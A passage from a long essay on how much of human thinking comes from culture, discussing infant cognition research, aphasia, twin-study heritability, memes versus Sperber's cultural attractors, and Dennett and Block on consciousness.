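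A common objection is that reading is a bad model, because it takes years of lessons and many people never learn it, while almost every child learns to talk without them. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes questions whether reading is harder to learn than talking. The difference in hours of exposure supports her doubt. A two-year-old who has spent ten hours a day around people talking has had about 7,000 hours of exposure, while a schoolchild who practises reading for half an hour a day would get fewer than 400 hours in two years.

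A better objection is that genes and culture could both be responsible. If a socially learned skill stays useful for thousands of generations, children who learn it easily will do well, and genes that make it easier to learn will spread. Through this process, which biologists call genetic accommodation, a gadget would slowly become more like an instinct. Heyes replies that accepting this would leave research on the origins of thinking without empirical constraints, because one could tell such a story about any ability. That is a good reason to demand evidence for each case, but not a reason to think genetic accommodation didn't happen. In *Cognition blindness and cognitive gadgets*, Heyes (2019) does place mental abilities on a continuum between gadgets and instincts, and says that evidence from cognitive science is needed to determine where each one belongs.

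Her test is whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain the ability. If they do, and children with more of that information do better, learning is the more likely explanation. If they don't, something must come from the genes. The Nicaraguan evidence is mixed on this test. It supports her view of mindreading, since people who had spent decades watching others without a shared language were bad at reasoning about false beliefs. It fits her view of language less well. Homesigners invent gesture systems with some real grammar, and the children in Managua created a language that no adult had taught them, so they seem to have contributed more to it than they learned from others.

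### What babies already know

If babies a few months old can do something, they probably didn't learn it from conversation. Researchers have looked for such abilities in many studies, mostly by measuring how long babies stare.

In one method, babies see displays with the same number of dots until they lose interest, then a display with a different number. If their interest returns, they have presumably noticed the change. Xu and Spelke (2000) used this method in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* and found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16, but not from 12. Wang and Feigenson (2020) tested 128 four-month-olds and found that they were less precise, but did notice a fourfold change. Newborns also seem to have a rough sense of number. According to *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009), they match a picture of several objects to a sequence of sounds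 by number. Since they see one and hear the other, they cannot be matching by colour or size.

However, if the total area stays constant, each dot has to be smaller in a group of 16 than in a group of 8, and *Relationships between magnitude representation, counting and memory in 4- to 7-year-old children* raises the possibility that Xu and Spelke's babies noticed the size. Starr and Brannon (2015), in *Evidence against continuous variables driving numerical discrimination in infancy*, addressed a related concern by keeping number and area fixed and changing only the total length of the dots' outlines. Seven-month-olds missed a twofold change, so babies don't seem to be better at detecting changes in outline length than in number. Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, examined how far the published p-values fall below the usual threshold for significance. They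 concluded that the evidence is real, but weaker for large numbers than for small ones, and called for larger replications.

The claim that babies can do arithmetic is shakier. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a Mickey Mouse doll, hid it behind a screen, and visibly added a second doll. When the screen came down, babies looked longer if there was only one doll. The blog post *Baby Einstein* (2019) notes that Wynn's two main results only just reached significance, with p-values of .046 and .047, and that the second relied on a more lenient one-sided test. Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. *Do infants understand simple arithmetic* (Simon, Hespos and Rochat) replicated it. *Perception Precedes Computation* (Moore and Cocas, 2006) found it using Wynn's kind of analysis, but a fuller analysis showed that the boys had not behaved as she would have predicted. *Findings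 of Addition and Subtraction in Infants Are Robust and Consistent* (Wynn, 2000) defended the finding against other critics.

Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, pooled 12 studies and found a modest effect in Wynn's favour, about a third of a standard deviation. *Baby Einstein* objects that pooling inflates an effect if failed studies go unpublished. Christodoulou and colleagues thought some of that bias was probable, but not enough to eliminate the effect. Even if the effect is real, the babies may be keeping track of particular dolls instead of adding. *Crossing the Boundary* would support that reading. It describes babies of 10 to 12 months who watch someone put crackers into two containers, then crawl to one of them. They choose the container with more when it is one against two or one against three, but choose at random when it is one against four, which would be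 no harder for someone doing arithmetic.

There is reason to be wary of small studies of babies in general. An influential finding held that babies prefer a puppet who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reports a coordinated attempt to repeat it, in which babies showed no preference. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* puts the sample at 567 babies in 37 laboratories. *An Investigation of Mental Rotation* reports two preregistered attempts to repeat a finding that babies can rotate shapes in their minds, and both failed. De Villiers and de Villiers describe many failures to replicate the claim that infants understand false beliefs. If true, that claim would undercut most of the Nicaraguan evidence.

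Babies also appear to expect solid things not to pass through each other or hang in mid-air. They look longer when this seems to happen, but *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that researchers still disagree about why. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured babies' pupils instead of looking times during four kinds of impossible event. They found no clear sign of a general surprise response, though with only 21 babies they could easily have missed one. These expectations can change with experience. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, adults and children aged four to six predicted that an object on a screen could pass through another after seeing it happen a few times.

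There is a case for an unlearned sense of number even without the evidence from babies. Fish, horses and monkeys can keep track of small sets without being taught. The Pirahã and the homesigners easily handled sets of up to three and estimated larger ones about as well as anyone who isn't counting. But *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf children who came late to language did worse even with one, two and three objects. Language may improve this ability without being its source.

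### Thinking after losing language

The homesigners never had a conventional language. Adults who lose their language to a stroke after decades of using it provide a different test.

Varley and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but Numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The men could no longer use a sentence's grammar to tell who had done what to whom, but they could still calculate, including with brackets, and they knew that swapping the numbers in a subtraction changes the answer. Varley and Siegal had reported in 2000 that a man with similar damage passed tests of false belief.

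In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) add evidence from brain scans to cases like these. The brain areas that respond strongly to sentences respond very little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other minds. They also argue that languages have the features you would expect of an efficient way to send messages. For example, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together.

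All this counts heavily against Mead's view that thought needs language, but much less against the origin claim. The three men had learned arithmetic at school, in words, long before their strokes, and they did their sums in written digits, symbols they also got from other people. An adult may no longer need language for a skill they could not have acquired without it. Fedorenko and her co-authors would not deny this, since they see language as a powerful way to pass on knowledge. If they are right about what it is for, language is mainly the means by which people get much of their thinking from others.

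Later work has supported both sides. Kean and colleagues (2025), from Fedorenko's group, found that the brain's language areas contribute little to logical reasoning, in line with the 2024 paper. De Villiers and de Villiers treat grammar as a tool that children use to reason about beliefs. These positions are compatible if children need this grammar while they are learning but adults can do without it, which would also explain why a man with aphasia passed a test that homesigners failed. But nobody has shown that the tests were equally hard, and very few people were tested on either side.

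### What a twin study measures

Twin studies seem to provide a percentage for how much of our thinking comes from others. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike in some respect, researchers attribute the extra likeness to genes.

Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined fifty years of twin studies in *Meta-analysis of the Heritability of Human Traits*. The studies covered 17,804 traits, both physical and mental, and came from 2,748 publications. They included more than 14 million pairs of twins, though many pairs appeared in several studies. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between people, and a shared upbringing for 17 per cent.

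These are shares of the *differences* between people, so they leave out anything that everybody learns. We therefore can't conclude from them that only about a sixth of what is in our heads comes from other people.

Suppose every child in a country learns the same numerals and takes a test of 100 sums. Without numerals, a child would get about 20 right with fingers and guesswork. Numerals raise the average to 80. Genetic differences move each child's score up or down by 10 marks, differences between homes by 5, and luck on the day by 5. Squaring these figures gives variances of 100, 25 and 25, or 150 in total. Heritability is the genetic share, 100 out of 150, or 67 per cent. Numerals account for 60 of the average child's 80 marks but none of the variance, because every child learned them.

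A perfect twin study would give the same answer. Identical twins share the genetic and home parts, 125 out of 150, so their scores correlate at 0.83. Fraternal twins share half the genetic part and all of the home part, 75 out of 150, so their scores correlate at 0.50. The usual estimate of heritability is double the gap between the two correlations, which is again 0.67.

Now suppose half the children live where nobody teaches numerals. They average 20 marks and the others still average 80, so each group's average is 30 marks from the overall mean.

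| Source of variance | All children learn numerals | Half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 100 | 100 |
| Home | 25 | 25 |
| Luck | 25 | 25 |
| Numerals | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 1,050 |
| Heritability | 67% | 10% |

Heritability has dropped from 67 to 10 per cent, although the genes and their effects have not changed. In a twin study, the numerals would count as part of shared upbringing, because both twins in a family learn them or neither does.

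In practice, genes and teaching work together. A girl with a talent for numbers may ask for number puzzles and get them, and what she learns from them will usually appear as a genetic effect in a twin study.

The same caution applies to twin results that seem to support the origin claim. Hughes and colleagues (2005) tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins on mindreading and traced most of the variation to their environments. This gives Heyes some support, but it only concerns why some five-year-olds are better at mindreading than others. If every child had the same mindreading instinct, it would contribute nothing to that variation, just like the numerals.

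### Which kinds of thinking are cultural?

Probably no one will ever be able to quantify the claim that most of a person's thinking comes from other people, because there is no agreed way to count the contents of a mind. But some kinds of thinking do depend heavily on other people. These include reading, telling time by a clock, practices such as promising and, for nearly everyone, thinking about exact numbers above three or four. Almost everything people believe about places they have never been and events they did not see also depends heavily on others.

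Other abilities owe little to teaching, such as estimating how many things there are, keeping track of two or three objects, and knowing that someone across the table sees something different. Adults without a conventional language have all of these abilities, and some animals have at least the numerical ones. Feelings such as fear and hunger also owe little to teaching.

Imitation, grammar and reasoning about false beliefs are harder to classify as learned or unlearned. The best guess is that each has an unlearned start and develops with a lot of help from other people. Suppose the woman on the stalled train realises that her friend, who hasn't heard about the delay, still expects her on time. She probably needed years of talk about what people think to reason like this so easily. But she would have learned very little from that talk if she hadn't taken an interest in faces and voices before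 she understood a word.

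## Are memes the right unit for what passes between people?

The unit claim is that the thinking people get from one another arrives in units, called memes. According to this claim, subtraction, "Auld Lang Syne" and the practice of promising are all memes, and they are common because people copied them more often than their rivals. The idea is attractive because a similar process produced eyes and wings without anyone designing them. But it could be false even if most of a person's thinking comes from other people. Most critics of memes accept that culture evolves in some sense, but they doubt that people copy ideas the way cells copy genes.

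### What selection requires

*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* gives the usual three conditions for evolution by selection, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions refers to genes, which Darwin knew nothing about.

Ideas seem to meet all three conditions. Bakers make bread in different ways, apprentices bake roughly as their teachers did, and some bakers train more apprentices than others. Selection could therefore produce good recipes that nobody understands. *Mental Evolution* (Rathkopf 2017), a review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, repeats a case from nineteenth-century Australia. The Yandruwandha got much of their food from a tough, seed-like part of a fern, which they ground into flour and cooked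 by an elaborate recipe. Only a few of the steps, such as mixing in ash, made the food digestible, and no one knew which. Cooking isn't an instinct, and as far as anyone can tell no cook had worked the recipe out, so it is reasonable to think better versions gradually displaced worse ones.

Dawkins asked for more than this. In the summary of his definition given by Gabora (2004) in *Ideas are Not Replicators but Minds Are*, a replicator lasts long enough to copy itself, makes many copies, and is still almost identical to the original after several generations. The last requirement, fidelity, is the hard one for memes to meet. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) point out in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that selection can work without fidelity, because exact copying is only one way for offspring to resemble their parents. The bakers would meet Lewontin's conditions even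 if no apprentice made quite the same loaf as the teacher. Memetics, the study of culture as a population of memes, made the stronger claim that culture has replicators too.

### Sperber's third condition

The French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that two things can be alike, and one can cause the other, without any copying. For B to be a true copy of A, three things have to hold:

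- A causes B.
- B resembles A in the relevant respects.
- The information that makes B resemble A comes from A.

Contagious laughter meets only the first two. If one passenger starts giggling and another joins in, the first laugh causes the second and sounds much like it, but the second passenger already knew how to laugh. In an example from Rathkopf, an app on your phone identifies a song that is playing, and you buy it. Hearing the song led you to get your copy, and the two sound the same, but your copy gets its form from the original studio track, so it won't crackle even if the speakers you heard the song on did.

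Much of culture fails the third condition in the same way. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can hear and imitate the sound, but she has to infer the meaning. When somebody looks at a terrier and says "what a nice dog!", she has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. The remark tells her very little of this, so she supplies the rest from what she already knows and how she sorts animals. So even a word, which looks like an ideal meme, seems to be partly copied and partly reconstructed.

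Their other example is a lecturer who misspells a word. A student taking notes writes it correctly, perhaps without noticing the error. A cell copying a gene normally copies any errors in it too, but the misspelling disappears the first time the word is copied.

In *The Trouble with Memes*, the anthropologist Scott Atran says that accurate transmission of culture is the exception. Claidière and colleagues think accuracy depends on what the learner wants. A child who wants to tie her shoes does best to copy the knot exactly, while an experienced cook will adapt a new recipe to his taste from the start. Printing and learning by heart are clear cases of copying.

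Defenders of memes argued that people must pass fairy tales on accurately, because the tales last for centuries. Sperber replied that they were assuming what they were supposed to explain. A tale could also last because people keep rebuilding it in the same way.

### A star and a scribble

Sperber suggested a way to separate these two explanations, and Scott-Phillips (2017) tried it on real people in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*. One person reproduced a drawing, the next reproduced that version, and so on down a chain. The starting drawing was either a meaningless scribble or a recognisable figure, such as a star. Only the recognisable figure kept its form down the chain.

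A photocopier would have treated both drawings alike. People who recognise a star draw a star, and they leave out any crooked arm in the previous person's version, as the student left out the misspelling. Scott-Phillips concludes that the two kinds of stability need different explanations. For genes, you have to explain how cells copy them so accurately, and for the star drawing, why a star is so easy to produce again.

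The star is a convenient choice, though, because everyone in the chain already knows what a star looks like. Much of what people learn from each other is new to them, and the evidence on that kind of learning is more mixed.

Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, had people learn a short tune on drums from two videos of a musician. The first showed his ordinary practice version. In the second, he either demonstrated the tune for a pupil or performed it for an audience, and his timing changed in both cases. Learners who copied would reproduce the altered timing, while learners who reconstructed would return to something like the ordinary version. They did some of each. People who learned from the demonstration tended to keep its tempo, while those who learned from the performance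 showed no clear tendency either way. In both groups, the rhythm (the relative lengths of the gaps between notes) was closer to the ordinary version. The learners might have remembered that version from the first video, but if so, people who needed more practice with the second video should have ended up sounding more like it, and they didn't.

In *Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children*, chains of children built marble runs out of blocks. On average, a shape feature of the original run had a 63 per cent chance of surviving to the seventh child, and a colour feature had a 9 per cent chance. A marble run needs the right shapes to work, but can be any colour. The survival rates don't show whether the children copied the shapes more carefully for that reason or each worked out again what a marble needs.

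### Drifting towards an attractor

A cultural attractor is a form towards which people tend to transform an idea each time they reconstruct it. In *Cultural Attractors*, Sperber (2011) gives the example of Little Red Riding Hood. The story would be simpler if it ended with the wolf eating the girl. Sperber guesses that someone who had heard only that version would either not bother to retell it (selection) or add a happy ending (attraction). Round numbers are attractors too. If the woman on the stalled train was due in at 7.28, she probably told her friend half past seven.

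A small model shows how much difference attraction makes. Let *x* be some measurable feature of an idea, and let *m* be the attractor. Each person moves the version they receive a fraction *a* of the way towards *m*, and adds a random error *e*:

new *x* = *x* + *a*(*m* − *x*) + *e*

If we ignore the errors, each person multiplies the distance from the attractor by (1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.2, about 11 per cent of the original distance is left after ten people (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

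Suppose the first drawing shows two lines meeting at 60 degrees. People who redraw simple figures from memory push angles towards 90 degrees, so let *m* be 90. Let the random error have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The table gives the average angle over many such chains, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| People in the chain | With attraction (*a* = 0.2) | Without attraction (*a* = 0) |
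|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0° ± 3.0° | 60° ± 3.0° |
| 3 | 74.6° ± 4.3° | 60° ± 5.2° |
| 10 | 86.8° ± 5.0° | 60° ± 9.5° |
| 100 | 90.0° ± 5.0° | 60° ± 30° |

A second set of chains starts at 120 degrees. With attraction, these average 93.2 degrees after ten people, so the two sets are only 6.4 degrees apart. If you saw one final drawing and guessed its chain's starting angle, you would be right about three times in four, compared with half by chance. You could learn more from the drawing about how people handle angles than about the drawing that began its chain. Without attraction, the two sets are still 60 degrees apart on average, and you would almost always guess right.

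Without attraction, however, the errors keep adding up. After a hundred people the typical drawing is 30 degrees out, so a tradition of this kind needs very accurate copying or some form of selection to last. With attraction, the spread stops growing at about 5 degrees. People who share a tendency can therefore keep a tradition going indefinitely even if they copy carelessly, while careful copiers without a shared tendency will eventually lose it. This depends on the size of *a*, which nobody has measured for most of culture. If it were 0.01, about 90 per cent of the original deviation would remain after ten people.

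Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, got a similar result from simulations. They scattered 100 items over a square and replaced them all at every step. Each new item started from a random old one and tended to land nearer the centre. The population became stable, although the items were not close copies and no item was more likely than another to be used as a starting point. Selection combined with accurate copying also produced stability, but it left a different pattern in the population, so researchers could in principle use historical records to tell which process had occurred.

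Attraction can even make one version more common than another when neither is better at copying itself. Claidière and colleagues imagine English speakers who borrow the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each use leads to five more of the same kind at the next step, so copying alone would not favour either pronunciation. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because people adapt the word to English sounds, while it takes ten uses of "day-ta" to produce one "dar-ta". In the model, "day-ta" starts as one use in a thousand and settles at 86 per cent.

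The concept of an attractor also has problems. Sperber says that an attractor is a statistical pattern and doesn't physically attract anything, so pointing to one explains nothing until somebody finds the cause. The cause may be human colour vision, which steers people towards the same typical red, or something in the surroundings, such as which fish are available to anyone making a hook. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found researchers using the term in four senses. For example, some meant a pattern in how people change ideas and others meant a point around which versions cluster, and the first doesn't always produce the second. Claidière and colleagues also count selection as a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, complain that "attraction" then covers any directional change in culture,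 and recommend keeping the word for cases where people mainly reconstruct ideas.

### Does cultural evolution need exact copying?

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture and genes evolve together, agree that people often copy badly. They think cultural evolution can still work, for two reasons.

First, a learner can combine several teachers. If ten cooks each independently misremember the salt in a recipe by about 10 grams, the average of their versions will be off by only about 3 grams. Learners can also follow the majority and ignore outliers. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* describes some support for this, in that people passed things on better after learning once from each of two demonstrators than after learning twice from the same one.

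The second reason comes from a 2002 paper in which Henrich and Boyd argued that strong attractors can make culture behave *more* as if it had discrete units. Suppose everyone who hears about the girl and the wolf ends up telling either a version where she dies or one where she escapes. No two people use the same words, but there are two rival endings, and if listeners prefer one, it will spread at the other's expense. Selection can then work on the endings, however loosely people repeat the rest of the story.

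Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, similarly blames both sides for taking the comparison with genes too literally. These replies defend cultural selection convincingly but memes less so, because they drop the fidelity that was supposed to make memes like genes. In the second reply, the "units" exist only because minds sort messy input into two kinds.

How much people copy also varies with what they are passing on. Acerbi and Mesoudi place babies' names and *Cinderella* at two ends of a continuum. Parents pick a name from an existing stock and leave it unchanged, while every teller of *Cinderella* recreates the story around the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, thinks this variety is the real obstacle to a single Darwinian theory of culture, because some cases resemble genetics far more closely than others.

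Whether a cultural change counts as selection or attraction can depend on the unit you count. Olivier Morin studied portraits in which, over time, a larger share of sitters look straight at the viewer. Painters may have preferred to copy portraits that already did this, which would be selection. Or each painter may have taken over a teacher's style and used the direct gaze a little more, which would be attraction. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin accepts that his data can't separate the two explanations, and that the answer may change depending on whether the unit is a portrait or a painter. This suggests that researchers sometimes choose the units instead of discovering them, which is awkward for the claim that memes are the right unit.

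### Dennett's looser memes

Dennett kept the word "meme" in his 2017 book but made weaker claims about memes. Rathkopf explains that Dennett took memes to be made of information, with words as the best example. Speakers of a language hear speech as a limited set of sounds, so small slips in pronunciation don't build up from one person to the next. Dennett could also count the student's corrected spelling as successful copying. She recognised the lecturer's word as one she knew, and for Dennett, two things are instances of the same meme if people take them to be similar.

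Dennett rejected Sperber's third condition outright. He argued that a performance has still helped a song to spread, or done "at least a bit of midwifery", if hearing it prompts you to get the song from somewhere else.

Rathkopf worries that this makes it hard to say what the theory predicts. People mostly agree on whether two spellings are the same word, but they disagree about whether two coats are in the same style. Where they disagree, a meme's success will depend on who happens to see which likenesses. Biologists call this kind of change drift, and it doesn't produce good design. Yet Dennett believed in memes mainly because they could explain good designs that nobody had planned, such as the fern recipe.

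Rathkopf also finds it hard to say how Dennett's position now differs from that of Richerson and Boyd, who reject the word "meme". At one point Dennett says that a meme is a way. If any way of doing anything counts, however it passes between people, then "memes spread" is almost as hard to deny as "people pick things up from each other". Rathkopf suspects that the concept of a meme will remain most useful where people copy strictly and understand little.

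### Could whole worldviews be what reproduces?

Gabora agrees with Sperber that ideas are not replicators, but for a different reason. The mathematician John von Neumann argued that a self-replicating system needs a code that it uses in two ways. It follows the code as instructions for building a new body, and it also copies the code without interpreting it, so that the new body can reproduce too. DNA works like this. A musical score tells players what to play but has no instructions for making another score. Gabora compares an idea to a radio signal, which keeps its form as it travels and may reach many radios without reproducing.

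She argues that the unit that reproduces is the whole network of ideas that makes up a person's model of the world. She compares this to the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of how life began, in which no molecule in the first living systems could copy itself, but each helped make some other, so that together they remade the entire set. Ideas in a mind are connected in a similar way, because we explain words with other words and one memory brings up another. Adults pass fragments of their network to children. A girl hears that day is the opposite of night, later applies "opposite" to black and white, and gradually fits such pieces into a worldview of her own. The copying is rough, and unlike genetic inheritance, it can pass on what the parent learned during life.

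This suits the eddy view, since what reproduces is now about the size of a mind. It also makes sense of cases that are hard to explain with memes. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (Gabora and Aerts, 2005) observes that children seem to pick up racial prejudice from those around them, although you can't point to any one phrase or gesture that transmits it. It also quotes Kauffman's complaint that memes don't account for new ideas. The Wright brothers' aeroplane combined a wing, a light engine, bicycle wheels and a propeller, and somebody had to have all four in mind at once.

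But a child gets her worldview from parents, teachers and friends, and it may not closely resemble any of theirs. Gabora can call a worldview a replicator only by relaxing the requirement of fidelity, much as Dennett did for memes. Her argument against single ideas as replicators relies on their lacking a code, but Lewontin's conditions for selection don't require one. Some things also pass intact between very different minds. An atheist can learn a carol from a priest and sing it note for note. Gabora is more persuasive when she argues that what happens to an idea after someone learns it depends on everything else that person thinks.

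### Why memetics faded

Memetics barely lasted beyond the 1990s as a research field. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) reports that the field's journal published 41 original studies between 1997 and 2005 and closed for lack of good submissions. Kate Distin, who wrote *The Selfish Meme* in 2005, dropped the term "meme" from the main text of her next book on cultural evolution and added an appendix to explain why. By 2020, Chvaja could identify only two well-known scholars still working on memes: Dennett, who died in 2024, and Blackmore.

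Chvaja compares memetics with gene-culture coevolution, the approach of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, which also began in the 1970s and now has its own society and several large databases. He thinks the difference goes back to Dawkins's argument that evolution needs discrete units, which made his followers feel they had to find out what a meme was. One proposed that memes are electrical states of neurons. Another said that they are pots, knives, songs and written words, and that ideas are merely their effects. Nobody could devise a test to settle the question, and Blackmore's broad definition avoided it.

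Most memeticists also insisted that memes often spread at their hosts' expense, so they had little reason to ask when learning from others helps people survive. The rival approach began with that question. Its mathematical models implied that people should prefer to copy successful individuals and common practices. In later laboratory experiments, participants imitated whoever was doing best, and chose the more common strategy when everyone was doing equally well. The approach could also explain some changes in genes. Most people have trouble digesting milk after early childhood, but where people have kept cattle for a long time, a gene that lets adults digest it has become common. None of this work required an exact definition of a unit of culture.

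Chvaja's comparison shows that the claim that memes are units produced few results of its own, but it doesn't show that memes are unreal, because he measures a theory's success by how many scientists use it. In 2019 Blackmore asked whether memetics was any different from the fast-growing theory of cultural evolution, and wrote that if not, "I might as well give up on memetics!" Sperber had noticed that the word "meme" has been an enormous success, even though most people who use it have only a vague idea of what Dawkins meant. People copied the word's sound well but not its meaning, as they do with "dog".

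### What the eddy view can do without

Most of the eddy view does not depend on memes, and Mead's version did not use them. Memes are probably the right unit for some things, such as carols, spellings and knots, but not for what people pass on in general.

However, the origin claim needs a correction. If learners rebuild much of what they receive, a shared idea is weaker evidence that one person got it from the other or that both got it from a common source. For example, two strangers may agree on which red is the reddest because they have the same kind of eyes.

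Attraction also fits the comparison with water better than memes do. In a real eddy, the boulder and the bank turn the water as it comes in, and Sperber's learners similarly reshape a story or a word as they take it in. Memes that carried their own form into a mind would be like river water that was already spinning when it reached the eddy.

The way minds change what they receive also needs explaining. Colour vision is mostly a matter of biology, but English speakers turn "dar-ta" into "day-ta" because of the English they learned as children. The student could correct her lecturer only because somebody had taught her to spell. Her correction fails Sperber's third condition because the right letters did not come from the lecturer, but they still came from other people. According to the construction claim, culture has shaped the mind itself.

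## Did culture build the mind and its sense of self?

The construction claim holds that culture builds the mind's abilities and its sense of self. This goes further than saying that culture changes how people use abilities they already have. English speakers who turn "dar-ta" into "day-ta", for example, could already hear before their language changed what they do with a new sound. Dennett defended an extreme version of the construction claim, in which human consciousness is largely a product of culture. The philosopher Ned Block answered that this is false for most of what people mean by "consciousness" and trivial for the rest. Blackmore agreed with much of what Dennett wrote about the self, but she thought the self was a harmful illusion that exists because it helps memes spread.

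### Dennett's argument against "memes versus us"

In October 1989 Dennett told a meeting of the American Society for Aesthetics that he had caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a song he thought dismal and had never chosen to remember. It is natural to think of a tune like that as an intruder, and of the mind as the place it has broken into. In the published lecture, Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, argued that this picture is wrong:

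1. Memes need human minds. Thousands of copies of a book can disappear within a few years if nobody takes in the contents.
2. Minds have limited room, so memes compete to get into them.
3. The memes that get in change the brain, and this makes it easier for other memes to enter and to spread again. A child who learns to read can then learn from any book in her language.
4. By the time a person can judge new memes, earlier ones have therefore shaped the judge. Even the standards of judgement, such as the ideas of truth and beauty, are memes.
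5. So no independent mind stands apart from all memes and decides which to let in. "Memes versus us" is a false contrast, because memes are part of what "we" are.

Dennett was partly correcting Dawkins, who had ended *The Selfish Gene* by saying that humans alone can rebel against their genes and memes. Dennett called the "we" who would do this a myth. People do reject ideas they grew up with, but a student who gives up her parents' religion for lack of evidence probably learned her standard of evidence from somebody else.

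Doubts about whether memes replicate barely weaken the argument, because you can restate steps 3 and 4 in terms of ordinary learning. A bigger problem is that people also resist ideas for reasons they never learned. A boy whose teachers tell him that fasting is noble still gets hungry, and his hunger gives him a reason to doubt them. Dennett granted that genes and memes can pull people in different directions, and thought it would be foolish to side with our genes. But the boy, who may never have heard of genes, is siding with his own desire to eat, which is as much a part of him as anything he learned at school.

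Dennett's third step also shows less than he needed. His examples were that literate minds differ from illiterate ones, and Chinese minds from French ones. An illiterate person already has a mind, so these examples show only that culture changes minds. He needed a further argument to show that a human mind is "an artifact created when memes restructure a human brain".

### Consciousness as a program

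In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett described human consciousness as something like a virtual machine, which is computer scientists' term for a machine that exists only as a program on another machine. For example, a phone running a calculator app behaves like a pocket calculator, although none of its parts is a calculator.

Dennett describes the brain as hardware that runs many specialised processes at once. They produce several versions of what is going on, in different parts of the brain, and these versions compete to influence what the person says, does and remembers. They never come together in one place for an inner viewer to watch, an idea he mocked as the "Cartesian Theatre". As a child learns a language and the habits that go with it, the brain acquires a program that sometimes makes it behave as if it dealt with one thing after another. In his view, the stream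 of conscious thought is this program running. He held that consciousness is "too recent an innovation to be hard-wired into the innate machinery", and called it "a huge complex of memes".

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) adapts a story from the psychologist Julian Jaynes about how people could have acquired such a program. In the story, our ancestors could speak but were not yet conscious. When they were stuck, they blurted out questions, and anyone nearby who knew the answer would give it. One day somebody asked a question with nobody around, heard it, and answered it. One part of the brain had the problem and another had the solution, but the two were not well connected until the question went out through the mouth and back in through the ears. People later shortened the route by asking silently.

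This applies Vygotsky's idea of private speech to the whole species, and Dennett presents it as speculation. He supports it with the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga's studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. When such a patient feels a pencil inside a bag with the left hand, the touch signals go to the right half, but the left half usually controls speech. Some patients got around this by pressing the pencil's point into their palm. Pain signals go to both halves, so the left half learned that the object was sharp and started guessing what it was, and the right half confirmed a good guess with a smile.

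The patients show that one part of a brain can inform another through the body. It is less clear whether people with intact brains rely on this. Gazzaniga and Dennett thought the operation revealed an ability everyone has, but the patients may have developed it because of the operation. Talking to oneself also can't be what keeps an adult conscious from moment to moment, since Hurlburt's volunteers were often conscious without inner speech. Dennett could reply that if talk installed the program, the program keeps running when the talk stops.

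### Block's objection

Block complained in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* that Dennett had never made clear which kind of consciousness he meant. Block called consciousness a "mongrel" notion and separated four kinds: experience, access, monitoring and self-consciousness. He divided self-consciousness into a simple and a sophisticated form.

| What "consciousness" might mean | Example | Did culture build it, according to Block? |
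|---|---|---|
| Experience: what it is like to be in some state | The taste of salt | Obviously not |
| Access: information is available for reasoning and for controlling action | A dog sees an open gate and runs through it | Obviously not |
| Monitoring: thinking that you are in some state | "Carry me, my leg hurts" | Very hard to believe |
| Simple self-consciousness: thinking about yourself in any way at all | A chimpanzee at a mirror wipes paint off its forehead | Probably not |
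| Sophisticated self-consciousness: thinking of yourself under some elaborate idea | Thinking of yourself as a single ruler of your own mind | Yes, but trivially |

Block accepted that culture has a large effect on experience, but he wrote that "we must not conflate cultural influence with cultural creation." To illustrate the influence, he borrowed Dennett's example of a lost Bach cantata that turns out to begin with the same seven notes as "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer", so nobody today could hear it as the people of Bach's Leipzig would have. He then compared experience to feet. People who have gone barefoot in the Himalayas all their lives have different feet from people who spend eight hours a day in narrow high heels, but it doesn't follow that culture created feet. He also argued that children must be able to see and hear before they can learn their culture, because they learn it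 by seeing and hearing. He thought it absurd even to ask whether Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had her first experience of eating at seven, when she began to learn language.

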